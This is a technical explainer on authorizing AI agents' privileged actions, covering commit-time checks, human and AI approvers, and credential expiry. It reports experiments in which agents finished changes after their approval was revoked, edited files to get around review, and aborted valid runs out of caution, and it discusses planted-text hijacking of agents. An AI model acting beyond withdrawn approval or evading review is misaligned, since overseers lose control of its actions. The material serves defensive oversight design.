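Commit-time authorization checks, at the moment of a change, that a valid approval covers that exact change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the most detailed account. In its opening example, an agent prepares a software deployment under an approval that the owner then revokes. The software, target and specification stay the same, so a check of the resource passes and the deployment succeeds without permission.

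Santos-Grueiro requires at least one complete justification with five parts. The last column applies them to the retailer.

| Part | Test at the moment of the change | At 02:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval still stands and names this exact change | Nobody has revoked the engineer's approval of "300 to 500 on the checkout database" |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The limit is still 300 |
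| Dependency | Everything that had to happen first has happened | For the restart, the new limit is in force |
| Binding | The command equals the approved one | Target, operation and value all match |
| Eligibility | The route to the change is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

A policy must always require the grant and the binding, but it can omit the premise, the dependency or the eligibility condition when a change doesn't need it. The parts often come from different systems. The approval service records whether the grant is still valid, the database holds its own limit, and the program that runs the agent tracks whether someone has cancelled the run. Each system signs its own statement. The agent can carry a reference to a justification but cannot write or alter one.

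In Santos-Grueiro's notation, x stands for the current state together with the proposed change, and C for the set of justifications presented. The rule is

CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J),

where Valid means that J has every required part, that trusted systems issued the parts, that all of them belong to J, and that each passes its test. The order of the conditions matters. One justification has to pass every test, and it is not enough that for every test some justification passes it.

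In his ticket example, someone approves a change to ticket 42 at version 7 (approval 3). An edit then moves the ticket to version 8, and someone approves the change for that version (approval 4). The owner later revokes approval 4, but approval 3 stays live. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for a justification matching the current version finds approval 3 for the first and approval 4's justification for the second. Both checks pass, even though no live approval covers the change at version 8.

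To prevent such mixtures, every statement carries the identifier of its justification, and the check rejects statements whose identifiers differ. If approval 4 were still live, it would be enough to let the change through, even with approval 3 out of date. Such mixtures appear only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and he reports none from a deployed product. The problem can arise in a system that collects approvals from several services, but hardly in a company with one approver and one approval per change.

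### Seventeen flaws in released products

Simpler failures occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (vendors' descriptions of flaws they have since fixed) for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In each case, the product did something that its approval did not cover.

In 12 of them, the approval never covered the action, even if nothing changed after the approval was given. Cursor's installation dialog hid some of a command's arguments from the user. OpenClaw accepted approval to run on one machine as permission to run on another. A Claude Code user could approve a plugin at a fixed version but get the latest commit on a branch with the same name as that version.

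In the other five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it. Another OpenClaw flaw let a queued action go ahead even if an administrator had tightened the policy while it waited.

The 17 cases do not show how common such flaws are, because 13 concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro chose the cases by rules he had fixed beforehand, leaving out four whose interpretation was debatable. Checking that an approval is recent would have helped with five of the cases, but not with the other 12, in which the product recorded or displayed too little of what it was about to do.

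Two common agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, do not recheck the approval or the outside state when an approved action runs. LangChain's approval component matches a person's decisions to the waiting calls by their position in a list, and the OpenHands development kit runs every waiting action once the user confirms. The OpenAI Agents SDK does look up the decision when the action runs, using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, but this checks only that the decision belongs to that call.

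### What agents did after an approval was withdrawn

Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models notice by themselves when an approval no longer holds. Each of the 18 tasks ended in a lasting change to a local service, which the instructions allowed only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another fact the approval depended on. The agent then got no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the status itself. The table shows how many runs finished the task with an unauthorized change when nothing blocked it.

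| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The first column overstates the agents' carelessness, because in many of these runs they could not have learned about the change, so finishing the task was bound to be unauthorized. But in 14 of the 36 runs per model, the agent could have found the change with its ordinary reading tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished 8 of those 14 without authority, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished 9.

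A notice worked very well for the three strongest models. It often could not help Qwen, which in 12 of its 15 failures had sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. The figures for Claude Fable 5 are less reliable because Anthropic's interface refused many of its runs under a rule about cyber misuse, and the table excludes those runs. All the tasks were synthetic, and each model did each task once per condition.

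The retailer should therefore notify the agent as soon as someone revokes a grant. This takes little effort and prevents most of these mistakes, but the agent will miss the notice if the owner revokes an approval just after the agent reads its last message. Only a check in the system that makes the change covers that case.

In a different experiment, the models saw an explicit warning that a required fact was no longer valid, and could only commit or abort. Qwen committed in 207 of 215 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 4, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. But GPT-5.6 Sol also aborted all 54 runs in which nothing was wrong, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 aborted 32 of them. The models had no way to check again, so this caution may not carry over to real work. If it did, an agent left to judge its own authority would sometimes fail to fix checkout even though it had a valid approval.

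Ordinary measures of success do not show whether an agent made a change after its permission was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three retail tasks from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, and withdrew it just before the first change. Four of the five models made the change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database. A retailer that judges its agent by the number of incidents it resolves would also miss these unauthorized changes.

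### Publishing code after a revocation

The trial closest to real operations used OpenHands, an agent that writes and publishes software. The agents had to fix two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, and publish the result to production. Under the release instructions, agents that lost approval for production had to publish instead to staging, a separately approved area for trying out new versions. Each model did each task twice under each condition.

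In one condition, the release service checked the code's version but not the approval, and the owner silently revoked the approval after the agent had read it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 of their runs. The code passed its tests every time, so the tests did not reveal the problem. When the service checked the approval at the moment of publication, it allowed all 12 legitimate releases by these models and blocked every release whose approval had been revoked.

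After a silent revocation and a refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. An agent can therefore continue working after a refusal if its instructions name a permitted alternative. At 02:10, that could be paging the on-call engineer with the evidence collected so far. Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to finish these tasks even when nothing was revoked, so their runs provide little evidence about revocation.

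### Making the check part of the change

The check should happen in the same indivisible operation as the change, not just before it. Santos-Grueiro compared four methods on three small systems (a browser, a ticket service and a service that publishes branches of work), using 12 changes that each method should allow and 12 that it should refuse. With no check, the systems applied all 12 forbidden changes. Checking the resource just before writing still let nine through, while a check inside the same operation as the write stopped all 12. Every method allowed the 12 legitimate changes.

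CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's program for selecting a valid justification, did no better in this comparison than a service that made the full check itself. The retailer doesn't need CommitGate, but the final check has to happen inside the operation that makes the change. If a broker reads the limit, finds 300, and sends the new value a moment later, the limit could change in between. If the database accepts a conditional command ("set 500 only if the value is still 300"), the broker should use it.

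In a two-step repair like this one, the first step can invalidate the approval for the second, as one of his LangChain tests showed. All five models grouped two writes that a person had approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain applied it anyway, but the protected version refused it. If the retailer tied both approvals to a single version number for all of checkout's settings, raising the limit would cancel the approval for the restart, and the outage would continue while the agent asked for approval again.

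Each approval should therefore depend only on facts that matter to its own action. In another comparison, Santos-Grueiro ran nine legitimate changes while something unrelated changed nearby. All nine succeeded with conditions tied to the action's own facts but failed with a counter shared by the whole service. For the restart, the conditions would be that the new limit is in force and that nobody has restarted checkout since the approval.

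### Single-use reservations and their delay

When the approval and the resource belong to different services, the database can check its own limit while it makes the change, but it cannot prevent changes in the approval service at the same time. The owner could still revoke the approval between the approval check and the database's check.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, in which the approval service checks the justification and issues a short-lived permit for the exact change. The permit specifies the approval, the resource's version, an expiry time and a single-use identifier. The service that makes the change accepts the permit and marks it as used in the same operation as the write, so it can't use the permit again.

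Using a reservation gives up some control over revocation. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the service still accepted the reservation through tick 12. A reservation can outlast a revocation by at most its own lifetime plus twice the permitted clock error. A reservation for the connection limit needs to last only about a second, so the exposure is small compared with that of a 20-minute grant.

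A very short lifetime can also cause failures. When 16 programs wrote to separate targets at once, about 95% of changes finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 wrote to the same target, only one could succeed regardless of the lifetime, because its write changed the version listed in the other reservations. This is the right outcome if two agents try to repair the same database.

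CommitGate adds little delay. Its first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer at the median than a simpler program with the same evidence. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one on average. The simpler program also checked the approval, so the sub-millisecond figure measures the delay added by CommitGate's selection method, not by checking itself. Even 57 milliseconds would not matter in a repair that waits minutes for a person. Santos-Grueiro did not test services in different zones or an outage of the approval service, during which the agent could not make the repair at all.

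### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved several properties of the scheme in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The main theorem states that every change recorded by a protected service had a complete, valid justification at the moment the service made it. It holds under these assumptions:

- every protected change goes through the service that makes the check,
- the check and the change are one indivisible operation,
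- the policy names every fact that matters for the approval.

The proof also shows that the approval belonged to the current version, but only if issuers are honest and identifiers are never reused. The limit on how long a reservation can outlive its approval holds only if the clocks differ by no more than a known amount. The proofs cover a model of the system, but not the Python programs that implement it or recovery from a crash. Santos-Grueiro says that his two prototypes with separate services don't meet the honest-issuer condition.

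The retailer would find the first and third assumptions hardest to meet. An administrator with a direct login to the database can change the limit without any check. Somebody also has to think of every relevant fact in advance. If nobody writes into the policy that the database's machine has too little memory for 500 connections, the check will pass and the database may crash.

### Using an approval only once

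A valid approval can still take effect twice. The scheme does not use up the original approval unless its policy requires it, and a single-use reservation doesn't prevent the agent from obtaining another. For example, if the agent restarts checkout but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may conclude that the restart failed and ask again, and the approval service may issue a new permit under the same approval.

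In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran three families of models on 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome of each action uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 46% after a timeout. These rates come from situations designed to be confusing, but an outage produces many lost confirmations and timeouts. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also tested four published systems for authorizing agents, and all four issued a fresh permit under the old approval.

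Their remedy is a permanent record that counts how often each approval has been used, regardless of the identifier on the permit. The service that makes the change also needs to use a fixed key to recognize a repeated attempt and return the earlier result instead of acting again. The record alone limits how many actions can start, but a retry after a crash can still repeat one. In their tests, the two parts together prevented every duplicate, and a plain record on a server did as well as their more elaborate design.

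Google's system has a limited version of this protection. If a request carries an identifier, Google Cloud ignores any request with the same identifier for 60 minutes after the first is completed. This stops an accidental second request for a grant, but not a second restart under an active grant.

Setting the connection limit to 500 a second time does no harm, but a second restart disconnects customers who have just started paying again. A temporary role does not limit the number of restarts, so the retailer has a good reason to route restarts through the broker as well and have it accept each approval for only one restart.

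## Choosing who approves and keeping approval from becoming a formality

A check at the moment of the change can confirm that somebody approved raising the limit from 300 to 500, but not that the approver read the request first. How much an approval is worth depends on who gives it and how many other requests that person has to handle.

### Who could approve the checkout repair

The person who gave an agent its task usually knows best what she wanted, so she is a natural approver for a coding agent that works while she watches. The retailer's monitoring agent, however, follows a standing instruction that someone wrote weeks ago, and that person is probably asleep at 02:10. A person who assigns a task also wants it finished, so she may be too willing to approve a risky step.

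The on-call engineer can respond at night and check the agent's account against the database's connection counter in about a minute. She may not know whether the database's machine has enough memory for 500 connections. The system's owner would know, but the company can't wake the owner of every system every night. Instead, the owner can choose the range of limits the broker accepts and write the procedure for undoing the change beforehand.

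Requiring two people reduces the risk that one tired, deceived or dishonest person lets a bad request through. Google Cloud's two-level feature, described earlier, allows up to five approvals at each level and emails the second level only after the first has finished. A single denial ends the request. Someone can belong to both levels but can approve only once, so the maximum setting needs ten different people. Because second-level approvers know that their colleagues have already agreed, they may rely on them. The retailer could ask the first approver to check whether the fault is real and the second to check whether the command is right.

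Only Administrators can approve actions in Azure SRE Agent. Microsoft recommends that role for managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders, and the lesser Standard User role for first responders. An on-call engineer with the Standard User role could ask the agent for the repair at 02:10 but would have to wake her manager to approve it. Making her an Administrator would avoid this, but it would also let her change the agent's connections to other systems and delete its conversation threads. None of the three built-in roles is limited to approving actions.

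The retailer has the on-call engineer approve the checkout repair. She sees from the database's own counter that all 300 connections are in use, reads the two commands, and approves a 20-minute grant at 02:13. It will expire at 02:33.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can carry out all of it alone. For elevation, the requester and the approver must be different. Google Cloud enforces the simplest form of this rule by not letting anyone approve their own request. The rule matters even more for agents than for people, because text planted in a log that can make an agent request administrator rights can also make it approve them.

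Giving the requester and approver separate accounts is not enough if one controls the other. Suppose the retailer runs a coordinating agent that starts other agents and writes their instructions. An approval from one of those agents adds nothing to the coordinator's own judgment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with helper agents in Claude Code. The helper receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when the main agent hands it over. A company should not let an agent approve another identity's request if either can create, instruct or log in as the other.

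Automatic approval can break the separation between requester and approver in a way that is harder to notice. Google Cloud suggests using service accounts or agent identities as approvers that check each request against a ticket in the company's IT system. If the monitoring agent opens a ticket whenever it finds a fault, and a second program approves any request that has a ticket, the agent in effect approves its own requests. The ticket has to come from a person or from an alarm that the agent cannot set off.

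The same person can also instruct an agent and approve its request. An engineer who tells the agent to fix checkout and then approves its request has approved her own idea, even though the log shows two accounts. In Azure SRE Agent, whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an Administrator, and Administrators can both instruct the agent and approve its actions. Microsoft lists no rule against doing both for the same change, so a company that wants two people involved has to make that rule itself.

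### How people handle frequent requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, but they do show that the same people often refuse when asked about something larger.

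Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The Decoder, summarizing an Anthropic study, reports that new users approve about 20% of sessions fully automatically and that users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. Some of this may be justified trust, but automatic approval by the user contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 31 of the reports, the user had seen a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

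In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate, though 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. But people are poor judges of their own vigilance. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how agents can deceive their users, 75.9% of participants said they check the AI's work, but only 24% noticed the initial security disclaimer.

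Approval fatigue is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which few people paid attention to permission screens when installing software, and many accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. The parallel is imperfect, because an on-call engineer has more at stake than someone installing an app. She also gets far fewer requests than a developer using a coding agent, so she may keep scrutinizing them for longer.

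### Experiments with harmful requests

To measure how many harmful requests people catch, researchers have to insert requests known to be harmful, because surveys and approval rates can't show this. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

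The testers' own code was not at risk, so 13.6% may be too low for people whose code is. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual review is weak, since it was promoting an automatic alternative. The low stakes less easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were the same throughout the session.

People did much better in the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, in which 80 unpaid volunteers made 12 decisions each. They refused 45% of the harmful requests with a conventional prompt and 76% with a screen that stated the combined effect of the agent's actions. With that screen, however, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and they also refused more legitimate requests (14% instead of 8%). The analysis was exploratory, and the screen's advantage over a complete log in time order could be due to chance. Half of the requests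 were harmful, so the volunteers were also likely to stay more alert than an engineer who sees one harmful request in several hundred.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports results between these two. In the study, 113 people who do not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Some of these were fairly mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, which a participant might reasonably have wanted.

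Reviewers can also work hard and still miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the output of an agent's work, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success varied a lot. The on-call engineer could make the same mistake at 02:10 by carefully confirming that checkout is down, which does not tell her whether 500 connections are safe.

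The share of harmful requests caught therefore ranges from under 14% to about 76%, depending on the people, the screen and how often harm occurs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is conceptual. None of these experiments tested on-call engineers during a real outage, so the retailer has to measure its own rate.

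### Letting a written policy decide

A written policy can approve or refuse some requests without human review. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes one in use on a platform for scientific computing. An agent there needs no approval to read, or to edit files in the user's workflow and data directories. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change its own permission settings. The user must also confirm every workflow submission.

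Such a policy gives the same result at any hour, and an agent cannot argue its way to an exception. But it can handle only the cases its author foresaw, and it works only if its rules settle requests without referring them to a person. In one of Yan's groups, 35 participants wrote four rules each, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them.

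This group blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, that was 20 percentage points lower than the rate among participants who decided on every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. Yan recruited part of the group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result still gives the retailer a reason to settle cases in advance by policy, including by refusing some outright, as the broker does with a connection limit outside its range.

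### Letting another AI system decide

Google's system accepts agent identities as approvers if an administrator enables this, but Google Cloud's overview of the feature gives no error rates. Anthropic has published figures for a comparable system, Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026.

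Auto mode sorts actions into three groups. Reading and searching run without review, as do edits inside the project. Everything else goes to the AI approver, which first applies a quick filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it in a slower second step. Anthropic shows the approver the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the approver towards allowing a bad command, and it removes tool results because planted text would appear there.

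An AI approver answers quickly and does not get tired. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate did not fall as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while they refused only 6 that it allowed. In Anthropic's review of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

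An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave much worse results. It used 128 prompts for operations work in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, possible damage or risk level was not. The table compares its results with Anthropic's.

| Tester | What the AI approver had to judge | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
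| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions from its own staff's use | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues | All 253 changes made in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues | The 160 of those changes that reached the approver | 70.3% | 31.9% |

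The difference comes largely from the tasks. An obviously dangerous command is easy to recognize, whereas Ji and colleagues tested whether the approver could tell how much a vague instruction authorized. Anthropic found the same weakness in the 52 real cases. In most of the misses it examined, the approver had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 17% rate is quite uncertain because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions. Ji and colleagues tested the system in April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened it since, so its current rates may be better.

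Over a third of the changes in the independent test never reached the approver. Claude Code allows edits inside the project without review, and agents that could not find the usual command often edited a file to get the same effect. A company therefore has to sort requests by their effect rather than by the tool used, or an agent can accidentally bypass review.

The information an AI approver uses can also mislead it. At 02:10, it would need to confirm that all 300 connections are in use to tell whether the fault is real. If it checks by reading the agent's logs, text that an attacker typed into an address field could influence its decision too. The retailer can instead have an ordinary program read the connection counter and pass only the number to the approver.

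The evidence that AI approvers resist planted instructions is limited. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack each agent, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the approver, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The approver's effect is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer. Willison, who writes about the security of coding agents, wants more independent confirmation of the Claude result.

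An AI approver and a person can also make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 13.6% of all commands but only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous ones that the AI approver allowed. Adding their review to the AI's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. A second AI approver built on the same model as the first may share even more of its mistakes. An attentive engineer would probably catch more than the testers did, but a company that counts an AI and a hurried person as two independent checks overestimates its protection.

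An AI approver also makes it even less clear who is responsible, so it needs a named human owner, just as the agent does. Anthropic recommends auto mode for most users but advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Sorting sixty requests a day

Companies can use different approvers for different actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent and recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The retailer could approve restarts of test services automatically under a policy, have one engineer approve repairs such as the one at 02:10, and require two people to approve anything it could not undo, such as overwriting a table from a backup.

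The same document suggests relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. A long series of approvals is poor evidence of reliability, because repeated approval can reflect fatigue instead of a real preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn. The retailer should look at what happened after each change. It could also copy auto mode's rule of sending the decision back to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

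The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of sorting. Suppose the retailer's agents make 60 requests a day.

| Scheme | How the retailer decides | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| One person reviews everything | 60 requests at 2 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Sorted by risk | 45 by policy, 12 by one person at 2 minutes, 3 by two people at 5 minutes each | 0 + 24 + 30 = 54 minutes |

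The sorted scheme takes less than half the time and gives the most dangerous requests five times as much attention, but it may still let more harm through. If 1 request in 200 is harmful, the retailer receives about 110 harmful requests a year (60 × 365 ÷ 200). If the single reviewer catches half, about 55 pass.

For the sorted scheme, let s be the share of harmful requests that the policy approves, and c the share of the remaining ones that people catch. The number that pass in a year is then about

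110 × (s + (1 − s)(1 − c)).

This is below 55 only if c is greater than 0.5 ÷ (1 − s).

| Harmful requests that the policy approves | Share of the rest that people must catch to match the first scheme |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% | All |

If the policy approved all 45 of its requests a day, and harmful requests were as common among them as among the others, it would let through about 82 harmful requests a year. Careful review of the other 15 requests a day could not make up for that. The sorted scheme is safer only if the policy approves few harmful requests and the reviewers catch enough of the rest. The lighter workload should help reviewers, but Yan's experiment gives some reason for doubt. In another of its groups, an AI model handled the eight requests it judged safe and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task.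 Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. However, with only 18 actions in the experiment, participants had little time to get tired.

To compare the two schemes, the retailer would have to measure

- how many harmful requests the policy approves,
- how many of the others one reviewer catches, and how many two reviewers catch together,
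- how many legitimate requests each scheme refuses or delays,
- how much damage the harmful requests that pass would do.

The second measurement has to cover the pair together. Two people who each catch half of the problems would together catch three quarters if their mistakes were independent, but fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds measures of the reviewers' mental workload and how well the company recovers afterwards.

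Real harmful requests are too rare for these measurements, at about one every three days, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. The retailer would have to plant harmless imitations among the real requests and make sure the broker never carries them out. Measuring a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 planted requests for each group of approvers.

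## Ending elevated access by expiry and revocation

The checkout grant that the engineer approved at 02:13 ends at 02:33. This could mean that the system removes the rule that gives the agent its extra roles, that the agent's credential stops working, or that the agent's open connections close. These events can happen an hour or more apart, and a product that handles one does not necessarily handle the others.

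### How long a removed role keeps working

Google's Privileged Access Manager ends a grant by removing the entry it added to the project's access policy. The agent may still be able to use the role until every service that checks its requests has received the new policy. This propagation delay is typically 2 minutes, but potentially 7 minutes or longer, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*.

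Expiry may take effect sooner than revocation. A temporary grant's policy entry contains its end time, so a service that already has the entry could compare that time with the clock, whereas an early revocation always has to reach the service first. But on Google Cloud, both the activation and the removal of temporary access can take time to propagate, so builders should plan for a delay in either case. A grant status of "Revoked" is supposed to mean that the requester no longer has access, although some services may still be applying the old policy.

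The delay also affects the start of a grant. At 02:21 the agent could be refused a command that its new role allows, and conclude that it needs a broader role. Its program should retry the command for a few minutes before letting the agent request anything else.

Some companies give temporary access by adding an account to a group that holds the role. In Google Cloud, a membership change typically takes several minutes to take effect and can take hours or longer. Google also notes that removing someone from a group is generally slower than adding them, which is a drawback for temporary access because it needs to end promptly.

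Azure can take up to 10 minutes to apply a role removal, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* (RBAC is role-based access control). Removal from a group can take longer, especially for managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Azure handles itself. Azure SRE Agent runs under one. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* explains that the identity's token lists its groups and that Azure caches the token for around 24 hours. Nobody can force an early refresh, so an agent removed from a privileged group may keep the group's rights for several hours. Microsoft recommends assigning permissions directly to the identity if that delay is unacceptable.

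### Credentials that carry the rights with them

The danger of a leftover credential depends on where the system stores access rights. In the retailer's design, the token only identifies the agent, and Google looks up the agent's roles when a request arrives. A token that outlives the grant therefore gives the agent only its usual read access. Other designs store the rights in the credential itself.

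On AWS, Amazon's cloud, an agent can get elevated rights by "assuming a role", which means exchanging its own credential for a temporary one with the role's permissions. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* gives a minimum session length of 15 minutes and a default of one hour. An administrator can set the maximum to between 1 and 12 hours. If the agent uses one role to assume another, the new session can last at most an hour.

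Suppose the retailer used AWS and let the agent assume a repair role until 02:40. The agent could assume it at 02:38 and receive credentials that work until 03:38. At 02:40, removing the agent's right to assume the role would only prevent new sessions, because the role itself keeps all its permissions.

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that credentials can't be revoked once issued, but an administrator can make them useless because AWS checks their permissions at every request. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* gives the procedure. When the administrator clicks a button, AWS adds a policy to the role that denies everything to sessions opened before a cutoff time. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that open while the policy is still spreading through AWS's systems.

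This procedure has two drawbacks for a company with agents. It shuts out everyone using the role, and colleagues may lose unsaved work. It also does not affect sessions opened after those 30 seconds. A person who is thrown out has to log in again and will probably ask why, whereas an agent's program may just fetch new credentials and carry on. The administrator therefore has to remove the agent's right to assume the role before revoking sessions.

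She can avoid disturbing her colleagues by denying only the agent's sessions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes several ways to single them out, including by "source identity", a label that the agent's program can set when it first assumes the role. Nobody can change the label afterwards, and it stays attached when the session assumes further roles, while the session's name can change each time. The denial must be explicit because some resources, such as storage buckets, have their own policies that may still let the agent in after the role has lost its permissions. Any such change can take a few minutes to take effect.

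### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Access tokens from Microsoft Entra last an hour by default. If an account is compromised, an administrator can disable it and revoke its refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The attacker then can't get another access token, but the current one keeps working for up to 90 minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026).

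Microsoft has a partial remedy called continuous access evaluation. Services such as Exchange and Teams subscribe to certain Entra events and reject a token after receiving one, even if the token hasn't expired. This is meant to be almost immediate but can take up to 15 minutes. Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours and argues that this doesn't weaken security because access now ends in response to events rather than after a fixed time. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good.

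That warning is justified for temporary elevation. The events for people include a disabled or deleted account, a changed password, and an administrator revoking all of a user's refresh tokens, but not the end of a temporary role. The feature is narrower for non-human accounts. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests sent to Microsoft Graph and to three events (someone disables the account, someone deletes it, or Microsoft rates it as high-risk). It doesn't cover managed identities, so a company can't use it to cut off an agent that repairs Azure databases under one.

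On-behalf-of access is harder to end because the rights in the borrowed token belong to the administrator who approved the action. Removing the agent's own roles at 02:40 does not affect those rights. To cut the agent off during a long investigation, the company might have to revoke the administrator's sessions in the middle of an outage, and even then the borrowed token could work until it expired.

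### Leases on database accounts

HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, can create a new database account for each grant. It attaches a lease, a record of how long the account may exist, and removes the account when the lease ends. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* describes several ways to end a lease early. An operator can revoke a single lease, or every lease under a given path, such as all the AWS keys that Vault has issued. Revoking the token an agent used to log in to Vault also revokes every lease the agent created with that token.

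A program can shorten a Vault lease by renewing it, because Vault counts the new period from the moment of renewal. If the agent finishes at 02:27 and its lease runs until 02:40, its program can renew the lease for one minute so that it ends at 02:28. But the part of Vault that issues the secret may ignore the requested period, so the program has to check the reply for the new end time.

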